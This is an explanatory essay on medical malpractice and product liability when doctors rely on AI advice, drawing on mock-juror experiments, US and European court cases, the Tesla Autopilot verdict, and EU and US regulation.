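In America, laypeople apply the rules on negligence. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment on how they might do so. About 2,000 American adults each read one of four versions of the ovarian cancer case, adapted from Price and colleagues. In every version, the hospital routinely used an approved AI called Oncology-AI, and the patient was harmed. The versions differed in whether the AI recommended the standard dose or the high one, and in whether the physician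 accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a high rating means less risk of liability.

The researchers compared four models of how people might judge the physician. People might care only about whether the physician followed the AI, only about whether the physician gave standard care, about both, or about neither. The results best fit the model in which people care about both.

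The September 2026 study that describes the German system repeated the experiment with new American participants, German adults and German physicians. It surveyed the laypeople in 2023 and the physicians in 2023 and 2024. The laypeople had to imagine that they were jurors in a lawsuit, and the physicians had to imagine that they were medical experts in one.

| What happened before the patient was harmed | Liability according to Price and colleagues | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
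|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advised standard dose, physician accepted | No | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| AI advised standard dose, physician gave high dose | Probably | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| AI advised high dose, physician accepted | Probably | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| AI advised high dose, physician gave standard dose | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(The paper prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a 7-point scale.)

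According to Price and colleagues, the physicians in the second and third rows face the same liability, because both gave a nonstandard dose that caused harm. The Americans in 2020 rated the one who had the AI's support 1.2 points higher. They even rated this physician above the one who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice, who should be safe from liability. Americans in 2023 rated these last two about equally.

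The ratings can be averaged in pairs to show how much each factor mattered:

| Average gain in rating | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From accepting the AI's advice | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| From giving the standard dose | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

In 2020, accepting the advice helped the physician almost twice as much as giving the standard dose. Tobia and colleagues predicted that this advantage would grow as AI became more common, but among Americans it fell by about two-thirds in three years. The later study counts as a replication because the four scenarios kept the same order, but it suggests that people's views of AI advice are less settled than the first results implied.

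The evidence that German physicians also judge colleagues by both standard care and the AI's advice is weak. They rated the physician who accepted the AI's high-dose recommendation as favorably as the one who accepted its standard-dose recommendation, and the effect of standard care wasn't statistically significant. Only 248 physicians remained in the analysis, too few to tell whether they cared about both factors or only about the AI's advice. They were also volunteers from four academic hospitals, and their views may differ from those of court-appointed specialists.

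The doctors were more lenient than laypeople, rating the decisions an average of 0.67 points higher than the Americans did. Across all three groups, accepting rather than rejecting the AI's advice changed ratings by only 0.44 points. If real cases work the same way, a doctor's chances of being found negligent may depend more on whether doctors or laypeople judge the case than on whether the doctor followed the AI.

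Both studies dropped many people who failed attention or comprehension checks. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of those who finished the survey, and the later study analyzed only 1,202 of its 2,291 American participants. The 2020 results held up when the researchers included everyone, but a court can't remove jurors who have misunderstood the case.

### Mock jurors and a missed bleed

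The chemotherapy experiments can't show whether having an AI makes a doctor better or worse off, because every version included one, but the experiments on the missed brain bleed have a version without an AI. Brown University reports that in 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to decide whether a radiologist was liable. They used the brain bleed case and one in which a radiologist missed a chest abnormality, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death.

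In the stroke case, the share who sided with the patient depended on what the AI had found:

| The AI's result | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI in the story | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | Half |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned its false omission rate | A third |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly three-quarters |

A radiologist who missed a bleed was therefore hurt much more when the AI had flagged it than helped when the AI had missed it too. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty". The penalty is partly reasonable, because a radiologist who dismisses a warning had a better chance of finding the bleed than one who never received one, and blame should increase with what a person had the opportunity to know.

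Bernstein suspects a less reasonable cause as well, which is that people tend to think AI is "magic" and never wrong. When participants learned how often the AI made mistakes, they became more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly contradicted it, which fits his explanation. A juror who assumes that every flag is right will see an override as reckless, but may see it differently after learning that, say, half of the flags are false.

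The explanation fits less well when the AI missed the bleed too. If people thought the AI was nearly perfect, its failure to find the bleed should already have suggested that the bleed was very hard to see. Learning that the AI makes mistakes should then have weakened the radiologist's excuse, but it made the excuse stronger. Perhaps the false omission rate, the share of "all clear" results that are wrong, convinced people that an "all clear" was reassuring. In the hospital from the last section, the AI leaves 9,075 patients unflagged, and 50 of them have a bleed, a rate of about 1 in 180. A radiologist could reasonably find that comforting, but a patient's lawyer would reply that the tool wasn't meant for ruling out bleeds.

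*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a later study by the same team, tested whether the radiologist's way of working matters. In the case participants judged, the AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist still reported no bleed. For 142 participants, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 106 of them (74.7%) sided with the patient. For the other 140, the radiologist read the scan first without the AI and then again with its result, and 74 (52.9%) sided with the patient. The difference is about 22 percentage points, though sampling error alone leaves it somewhere between roughly 11 and 33.

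The double read lowered the share of participants who sided with the patient to just over half, about what it was without any AI in the earlier experiment. Reading twice therefore seems to have roughly cancelled the AI penalty, though the two experiments had different participants. The radiologist was still at considerable risk of being found liable.

According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, jurors may see a double read as a deliberate process and a single read as passive deference to the AI. But both radiologists overrode the AI's flag, so neither deferred to it. People may have thought that two reads are more careful than one, or they may have given the radiologist credit for forming an independent opinion before seeing the flag. The experiment changed both the number of reads and whether the first came before the flag. Adding a third group, in which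 the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the flag, would help separate the two explanations.

Reading every scan twice takes time, and Bernstein told AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each practice has to weigh that time against the lower legal risk. A hospital wouldn't know in advance which scans will end up in court, so it would be paying for a second reading of all of them. The study covered only cases in which the AI correctly flagged an abnormality. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a double read would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses one.

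### What a trial would add

In all of these experiments, the patient has already been harmed. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's legal risk also depends on how likely harm is. Suppose that half of jurors would side with an injured patient whose doctor followed the AI, and three-quarters with one whose doctor overrode it. Overriding would still be legally safer if it reduced the chance of harm by more than a third. A doctor who is confident that the AI is wrong may therefore have nothing to gain by following it.

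Many doctors won't be that confident, and wrongly dismissing an AI flag carries more legal risk than wrongly accepting one. Froomkin and colleagues note that missed findings are the radiology errors most likely to lead to malpractice claims. A radiologist who gives in to a false flag may order another scan, which costs money and worries the patient but rarely ends in court. Bernstein's colleague Grayson Baird told Penn State that this creates a strong incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients suffer the resulting anxiety and extra tests.

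The AI's advice was right in every version in which the doctor rejects it and wrong in every version in which the doctor accepts it. So when participants favor doctors who followed the AI, they may be reacting to the fact that the rejected option would have saved the patient. Baron and Hershey's gambling experiment showed the same reaction without any advisor. This design was hard to avoid in a realistic case, because a patient who sues has to show that a different decision would have prevented the harm. As a result, participants never saw the many overrides that turned out well.

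Participants also heard no expert witnesses. In the chemotherapy case, an oncologist might tell the jury that no competent doctor would give five times the standard dose without extraordinary evidence, whatever a computer recommended. An expert for the other side might describe trials in which the AI outperformed specialists. Tobia and colleagues suggest that jurors might generally defer to the expert who favors the AI, but nobody has tested this in their scenario. In Bernstein's experiment, error rates alone reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third, which suggests that expert evidence could change many minds.

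Jurors also have to reach a verdict together. If juries of 12 were drawn at random from the participants in the double-read study, about 94% would start with a majority for the patient after a single read, and 47% after a double read. If juries usually adopt their initial majority's view, the radiologist's way of working could matter even more in court than in the experiment. But many juries have to be unanimous or nearly so, lawyers remove some jurors, and a determined minority can sometimes win the argument or settle for smaller damages.

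An American judge can rule for the doctor before a case reaches a jury if no reasonable juror could find a breach. This matters most for the physician who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice. Participants in 2020 gave this decision the second-lowest rating, but a judge might dismiss the claim if the experts agreed that the dose was standard. Froomkin and colleagues also describe a "two schools of thought" rule, which protects a doctor whose choice a minority of specialists support when the evidence is disputed, but they doubt that it would protect doctors who refuse to adopt something demonstrably better.

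### Real cases and records

Court rulings would settle some of this, but there are few to learn from yet. Price and colleagues found essentially no case law on medical AI in 2019, according to Ridley. The 2026 replication still cites the shortage of real negligence cases as a reason for using invented ones. Patients may have sued without producing a ruling, since most claims settle privately and the rest can take years.

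When such a case does reach court, much will depend on which records the hospital kept. Berz discusses two English rulings on missing evidence. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had failed to carry out required noise measurements, so the court viewed the injured worker's evidence more favorably. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the court refused to hold a missing call log against the defendant because nobody had a duty to keep it. A hospital that deletes AI output it had a duty to store could therefore weaken its own defense. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to keep their logs for at least six months, but that may not be long enough, since patients often sue later.

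Berz also wants doctors to record how they dealt with the advice. A radiologist who overrides a flag might need only one line, such as a note that the bright spot is calcium and looks the same as on last year's scan. An expert could check that reason against the images. If the radiologist leaves no note and the patient later has a bleed, the jury will have to rely on the radiologist's memory of a scan read in a few minutes, perhaps years earlier.

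## When the developer or the institution is liable too

A patient who can't show that the radiologist was careless has no malpractice claim against the radiologist, but the company that made the AI or the hospital that installed it may still owe compensation. If the radiologist was careless, the company or hospital may have to share the cost. In the United States, developers rarely pay. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) reports that malpractice law holds physicians accountable whether or not they used AI, and that no federal statute assigns shared responsibility when AI influences care. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall, told AJMC that software companies usually have little exposure, which leaves individual practitioners in hospitals to bear the liability.

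### Court decisions on harmful software

Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, both in medicine and elsewhere. Few of the medical decisions concerned AI itself, and courts didn't seem to treat it differently from ordinary software.

Some of the patients sued over software that manages care. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a drug-management program's interface led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't, and the court upheld the claim that the interface was defective. Others sued over software inside a device, such as an infusion pump that gave a lethal dose of morphine after someone reprogrammed it incorrectly.

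*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023) most closely resembles the stroke case. A heart-screening program gave a "normal" result for a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects. The physicians followed it, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial, which alleged that they should have scrutinized the result or reached the right answer independently. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the developer wasn't a "healthcare provider" under state law and partly because its license agreement gave physicians the final decision.

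The physicians in *Lowe* made the right decision, but the software misled them about whether they had carried it out. In *Sampson* the software gave a wrong opinion and the physicians accepted it. Developers may therefore be less likely to be held liable when their software gives doctors bad advice than when it misleads them about their own orders, though two cases can't establish a rule. Mello and Guha found that other courts had allowed negligence claims against developers, and they expect the outcome to depend on the state and the contract. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* also finds no clear framework for claims against AI developers.

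### Whether software is a product

Product liability lets an injured person recover from a manufacturer by showing that a defect in the product caused the injury, without proving that anyone at the company was careless. That could help a patient whose radiologist behaved reasonably. But courts developed these rules for physical goods, and Mello and Guha found that courts were reluctant to extend them to something intangible.

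Product liability can also be hard to apply to advice, as *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) illustrates. New Jersey judges consult a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. A few days after the state released one defendant, he killed Christian Rodgers, and Rodgers's mother sued the foundation behind the score. A federal appeals court held that the score wasn't a product because it was neither tangible nor sold commercially. The court added that information, guidance and recommendations aren't products either, partly because liability for them could conflict with free speech.

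A later ruling was more favorable to injured people. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app, as far as they concerned the design of the app and not the ideas in its output. A missed bleed is hard to classify under that distinction, because the message "no bleed" is information but the threshold that produced it is a design choice.

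A patient harmed by a bleed detector has a better argument than Rodgers's mother, because companies sell such detectors and the FDA regulates them as medical devices. But regulation can also block the patient's claim. Mello and Guha mention preemption, which blocks claims in state courts over certain devices that the FDA has already reviewed. The Supreme Court applied it in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) to a device that had passed the agency's most demanding review. Most AI tools go through a lighter review, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, and preemption is usually a weaker defense for them.

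### What counts as a defect

Even if a detector is a product, one wrong answer doesn't make it defective. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written in support of the carmaker Tesla, describes the two tests Florida courts use to decide whether a product is defective. Under one of them, the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in its intended or reasonably foreseeable use. If Bernstein is right that people tend to think AI is more accurate than it is, jurors applying this test could treat an ordinary missed bleed as a defect.

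Under the risk-utility test, the injured person has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the product wasn't reasonably safe without it. For a detector, the obvious alternative is a more sensitive setting. The AI in the invented hospital flags 90% of bleeds and 5% of healthy patients. Suppose a more sensitive setting would flag 95% of bleeds and 15% of healthy patients. Among 10,000 patients, 500 of whom have a bleed, it would flag 25 more bleeds and 950 more healthy patients. The radiologist finds 80% of bleeds without help, so she would already catch about 20 of those 25. The new setting could therefore save at most 5 patients.

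Whether catching bleeds in 5 more patients justifies 950 more false alarms depends on how much harm each false alarm does. Radiologists who see many more false alarms may also start to ignore flags. A reasonable developer could choose either setting. But the patient who sues will be one of the 5 whose bleeds were missed, and the jury will learn that a simple change to the setting would have flagged that bleed. Outcome bias can distort judgments about a design, as it can with judgments about a doctor.

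Mello and Guha found that patients often lost their cases because they couldn't identify a specific flaw in the software. Showing that it made an error wasn't enough without showing how and why. Opaque AI makes this very difficult, so a patient may do better to criticize choices that people made around the model. A lawyer can find out that the training data included few elderly patients, or that the developer knew of a weakness and didn't mention it, without being able to explain why the AI misread one scan.

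### Warnings that stop at the doctor

A manufacturer normally has to warn the people who use its product about its dangers. For prescription drugs and many medical devices, most American states instead apply the learned intermediary doctrine, which lets the manufacturer meet its duty to the patient by adequately warning the doctor, because the doctor knows the patient and can weigh the risks. A patient who never heard about a danger therefore can't win a failure-to-warn claim if the doctor was adequately warned. Even when the warning was inadequate, the patient usually has to show that a better one would have changed what the doctor did.

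Courts have had few chances to apply the doctrine to AI advisors, but a developer could invoke it after a missed bleed by pointing to a label that warned radiologists not to rule out a bleed just because the software hadn't flagged one. If the developer had also honestly reported how often the software misses bleeds, it would argue that it had told the radiologist everything the patient could ask for. If it had hidden a high miss rate for small bleeds, the patient would have to prove that the radiologist would have looked harder after learning of it. That is as difficult as proving what difference a flag would have made.

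The doctrine assumes that a doctor can act on the warning. A doctor warned that a drug can damage the liver can check whether the patient has liver disease, but a warning that a detector misses one bleed in ten doesn't help the doctor tell which scans to distrust. Lang and colleagues describe this anticipatory gap, which suggests that courts should require more before they treat an AI warning as adequate, such as error rates for particular kinds of bleed and patient.

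The doctrine concerns warnings, so a developer can't use it to answer a claim that the design was defective. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), Washington's highest court held that the maker of a surgical robot had to warn the hospital that bought it as well as the surgeon. When someone follows a chatbot's medical advice at home, there is no doctor in between, so the reason for the doctrine doesn't apply.

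### The hospital's staff and the hospital's choices

A hospital can be liable even if it did nothing wrong itself. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so if a careless radiologist is an employee, the patient can collect from the hospital. Many American radiologists work for separate practices, in which case the patient may have to show that the hospital presented the radiologist as its own staff. If the radiologist read the scan properly, the hospital is not liable on this basis.

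The hospital may also have been negligent itself. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's highest court held that hospitals owe patients safe and adequate equipment, competent doctors, supervision of their work, and rules that ensure good care. All four duties are relevant to AI because a hospital chooses the tool, decides who uses it, monitors how they use it and writes the policy on overriding it.

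Monitoring is probably where a hospital has the most control and its doctors the least. Conteh and colleagues report that some AI radiology systems performed much worse in hospitals whose patients differed from those in the training data. If a detector found 90% of bleeds in the developer's tests but only 75% in the invented hospital, it would miss 125 of the 500 bleeds there instead of 50. A radiologist who reads scans one by one is unlikely to notice the drop, but the hospital could detect it by comparing a few months of the detector's flags with the final diagnoses.

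The hospital may also decide what the tool replaces. Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* describes a nurse whose hospital has an AI tool for sepsis. The tool checks 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when the predicted risk reaches 25%. Before that, nurses screened patients at the start of each shift by observing them and using a simpler calculator. A patient whose predicted risk is 24% triggers no alert. If the hospital dropped the old screening and that patient dies of sepsis, it is hard to see what the nurse did wrong, and responsibility may lie with whoever set the threshold and whoever ended the screening.

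Mello and Guha describe *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, in which patients alleged that the hospital had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. Because the software managed administrative functions, the patients could sue for ordinary negligence rather than malpractice, which often has extra procedural requirements.

Under Chinese law, a hospital is liable if its medical staff fail to tell a patient what the law requires and harm follows, according to Zhang (2026) in *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*. In one case, a patient's eyelid drooped after surgeons removed a benign growth in 1999. The treatment was appropriate, but the court held the hospital liable because its record of the talk with the family didn't clearly disclose that risk. Zhang thinks doctors have to disclose more when they use AI. A Chinese hospital that used AI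 without telling patients could therefore face a claim even if its doctors read the patients' scans carefully.

The public seems ready to hold hospitals responsible as well. In 2026 *npj Digital Public Health* published two experiments, with 299 and 602 participants, on how people react to a hospital after an adverse event. People attributed more responsibility and were more likely to pursue legal action when AI was involved than when only a human doctor was, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust*. The experiments also varied how involved the physician was, and the reaction was weaker under some conditions. These results suggest that a hospital can't count on AI to deflect blame from its staff. But the participants were responding to short stories, and saying you would sue is much easier than suing, so the experiments can't show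 how many injured patients would do it.

### Contracts that move the loss

Hospitals and developers can agree in advance who will pay by signing an indemnification clause, in which one party promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims. Mello and Guha suggest that developers should pay for errors in the model's output and hospitals for poor deployment or misuse. They also recommend that hospitals bargain for minimum insurance and for information about how developers validated the model.

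It is hard to distinguish an output error from misuse when the AI only advises. If the detector misses a bleed and a hurried radiologist trusts it, the developer will call it misuse and the hospital will call it an output error. Both descriptions are true, so if a contract divides liability using only these terms, the dispute may have to be settled in court.

A patient hasn't signed the license and normally isn't bound by it. It can still hurt the patient, as in *Sampson*, where the court relied on its terms to decide what the developer owed. The radiologist may never have seen the license, since the hospital negotiates it. A clause that makes clinicians responsible for every decision can therefore affect both the patient and the radiologist, who have the least say in it.

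Whether hospitals can refuse such clauses depends on the market. Mello and Guha wrote in 2024 that developers were competing for contracts and buyers could bargain. Two years later, Sheppard told AJMC that he expects software companies to be better placed to protect themselves. A large hospital system may still get good terms, while a small clinic probably has to accept the standard license. Outside medicine, ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves clients to bear losses caused by its AI agent.

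### How a jury divided fault between Tesla and a driver

When several parties are at fault, most American states use comparative fault, under which the jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault. The best-known recent example involves driver assistance rather than advice. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot system through Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

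Autopilot does part of the driving while the driver supervises, whereas an AI advisor leaves the whole action to a person. As the Chamber points out in its brief, McGee was also doing some of the driving in this crash, because his foot was on the accelerator. But the jury still had to compare his carelessness with the conduct of a company whose system had made it easier.

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Michigan Public (2025) puts the total compensatory damages at $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages to punish and deter, so Tesla owes about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the victims and wasn't a defendant,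 so Tesla could blame him at trial without his mounting a defense.

The victims argued that Tesla should have:

- prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for;
- used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention;
- made the car brake automatically for hazards outside its lane.

Marquette University Law School adds that they criticized the name "Autopilot" for making the system sound more capable than it was. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replies that none of the three features was standard in 2019 and that no car on sale then would have prevented the crash. It also argues that braking for hazards outside the lane would cause false alarms and rear-end collisions.

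Similar arguments could arise over a bleed detector. A developer could make the software reject types of scans it was never tested on, and warn the hospital when a radiologist always agrees with the AI within two seconds. If a jury accepts that distracted drivers are foreseeable, it may accept that tired radiologists are too. The argument about false alarms applies even more strongly, since a detector that warns about everything is useless.

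Tesla owes only its own share of the compensation because Florida abolished most joint and several liability in 2006. Where that rule survives, an injured person can collect the full amount from any party at fault, who can then try to recover the others' shares. Under that rule, Tesla could have had to pay all $129 million and then pursue McGee for his 67%, about $86 million.

The choice between these rules determines who bears the loss when one party can't pay. Suppose a jury awards a stroke patient $5 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the radiologist, 30% to the developer and 10% to the hospital. The developer, a start-up, has gone bankrupt. If each party owes only its own share, the patient loses $1.5 million. Under joint and several liability, the patient gets the full $5 million, but the hospital may have to pay far more than its 10% share.

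Comparative fault is harsher on people who are both decision maker and victim. Most drivers in fatal Autopilot crashes died in them, and Marquette University Law School notes that in most states a driver found 67% at fault would collect nothing. Someone who takes the wrong dose of a medicine on a chatbot's advice is in a similar position. In contrast, a hospital patient who lets doctors decide has usually done nothing a jury could count against them.

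In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict and wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal reports. Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, with the Chamber's brief of 9 July 2026 as the latest update. One issue is the punitive award, which the Chamber criticizes in its brief as almost five times the compensation. That is correct for Tesla's share of the compensation, but the award is only about 1.6 times the total harm that the jury found. Tesla also says that a pre-trial agreement will greatly reduce what it pays, according to Michigan Public. The 33% is one jury's view of one driver, so it should not be treated as a standard share for software.

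### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), includes software in its definition of a product. National governments have until 9 December 2026 to put it into their own law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so a detector that hospitals bought earlier generally remains under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software.

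Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's new law applies to apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. But Januschewsky (2026) reported on 4 December in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet sent its bill to parliament. A private person can't enforce an overdue directive directly against a company, so until the bill passes, an injured Austrian will have to rely on existing Austrian law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

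Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider both the product's instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use. If a developer knows that busy radiologists treat a missing flag as an all-clear, a label telling them not to may not be enough. Courts also have to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, which arguably describes a bleed detector that misses a bleed. This is only one of several factors, so a single miss isn't necessarily a defect.

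The directive also eases the problem of proof that defeated many of the patients in Mello and Guha's study. If an injured person makes a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that they are likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, and it avoids liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It usually can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose later if the cause was its own software update or its failure to supply one needed for safety.

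For AI advisors, the most important provision may be that a company's liability isn't reduced when someone else's act or omission also caused the damage. A developer therefore can't pay a patient less because the radiologist should have caught the bleed. On findings like the Florida jury's, a carmaker would owe the victims full compensation instead of a third, and could then seek a contribution from the driver under national law. The patient still has to establish, with or without the help of a presumption, that the defect caused the injury, which it didn't if the radiologist ignored the AI.

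Under the directive, a developer can't use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person, so a clause like the one in *Sampson* wouldn't protect it from a European patient's claim. Hospitals aren't normally manufacturers, but the directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A hospital that builds its own detector could be liable as its manufacturer, and so could one that substantially modifies a bought system outside the developer's control and puts it into service.

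Much of the harm that AI advisors do falls outside these rules, which cover death, injury, damage to private property and data, and the losses that follow from those. As ActuIA points out, they don't cover financial losses that don't follow from such harm. If a bank wrongly refuses someone a loan because of a faulty credit score, that person gets no compensation under these rules.

Another proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove causation in claims based on carelessness, including claims against organizations that use AI. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return, while centre-right members argued that Europe needs less regulation, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The withdrawal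 matters less for AI advice because, according to a recital in the proposal, the directive didn't need to cover damage from a human decision in which AI only provided information or advice. The recital's reason was that such damage can be traced to the human, which is also the reasoning that leaves doctors liable.

### Duties that apply before anyone is harmed

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies and institutions build and use AI, but doesn't itself give injured people a right to compensation. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use (summarized in the European Commission's *Article 14*). The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Article 26 requires institutions to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence,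 training, authority and support (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*).

These duties should make it harder to blame a doctor for an outcome the doctor had little control over. A hospital that gives a radiologist 30 seconds per scan has arguably not provided the necessary support, even if its policy allows the radiologist to override the AI. The duties are awkwardly divided, though, because the developer has to design the system so that users can stay aware of automation bias, but the hospital controls workload and staffing, which also affect that bias.

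The duties haven't started yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them. They will apply to standalone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report (2026). National Law Review lists credit assessment, employment and law enforcement among the standalone uses, and medical devices among the regulated products. Once the duties apply, a developer's breach could also help a patient win compensation, because the Product Liability Directive presumes a product is defective when it violates mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the patient suffered.

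American rules are more scattered. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can still argue that someone else was at fault. The law therefore changes little when an AI only gives advice. If a developer is sued over a missed bleed, its best defense is that the radiologist made the decision, and AB 316 still allows that defense. The law does prevent a hospital from defending itself by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

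A 2024 federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars health-care providers that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", which include AI advisors. Since May 2025, it has also required providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk that these tools discriminate. Providers have these duties even if the developer built the bias into the tool.

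The focus on inputs leaves out bias that comes from what an algorithm predicts. Conteh and colleagues cite a study by Obermeyer and others, which found that a common algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were, so too few of them qualified for extra care. The algorithm didn't use race. It predicted future medical costs, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The general ban on discrimination could still apply to such a tool, but a hospital that checked only whether race was an input wouldn't find the bias.

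FDA policy affects liability more indirectly, by determining which advisors the agency reviews. Under a 2016 statute, software that gives recommendations to health-care professionals isn't a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that the professional must be able to review the basis for the recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that analyzes medical images can't qualify, so a bleed detector is a device even if it explains its findings. A program that reads a patient's record and suggests a drug, citing the guideline it used, may not need FDA review. The FDA's 2022 guidance excluded from this exemption software for time-critical decisions, where a doctor has no time to check the reasoning. A January 2026 revision loosened other parts of the policy, including the rules for software that offers a single recommendation when only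 one is clinically appropriate.

The test is sensible if doctors check the basis of each recommendation. But an explanation can make them defer more readily, as it did in Orson Xu's study when physicians saw the AI's answer first. The explanation that keeps a program out of FDA review also gives its developer an argument in court, since a doctor who could have checked the reasoning but didn't looks more careless than one who wasn't shown any.

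## Rules for dividing responsibility and their effect on decisions

Doctors may make different decisions depending on how they expect courts to divide responsibility if a patient is harmed. A rule that is fair to doctors, hospitals and developers can therefore lead to worse care, and an unfair one can improve it. Regulators, hospitals and legal scholars have proposed several rules, and a few experiments suggest how people behave under them.

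### The decision maker answers for everything

Under the simplest rule, whoever makes the decision is responsible for the result, whatever the AI recommended. Medical regulators mostly take this view. In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, calls the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and accountable for any harm. The Medical Council of New Zealand tells doctors in its *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) that they remain responsible for all their clinical decisions.

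The best argument for making doctors bear all the responsibility is that everyone knows in advance who must answer for a bad outcome. Patients know whom to ask, and doctors have a reason to check the AI. Medical boards also have a practical motive. As the FSMB acknowledges, they regulate doctors and have no power over the tools, so a board that wants to prevent harm from AI has to act through doctors. That explains why boards adopt the rule, but it doesn't show that doctors should bear all the responsibility.

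The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) wants doctors who follow an AI to have a reason for doing so, and warns that following it without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. Doctors who override the AI should document why and be ready to defend the choice if the patient does badly. So the FSMB judges doctors who follow the AI by their reasons, while those who override it also have to worry about the result. The Medical Council of New Zealand asks doctors to check AI output only as far as is reasonably practicable, and to record their reasoning when they reject a recommendation and this has significant implications for the patient. Doctors who accept a recommendation ordinarily need only note that AI influenced the decision, which makes accepting slightly less work.

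So far, few British doctors have faced complaints involving AI. Patient Safety Learning (2026) reports that the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, received eight such complaints in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. Only two of the 2025 complaints led to an investigation.

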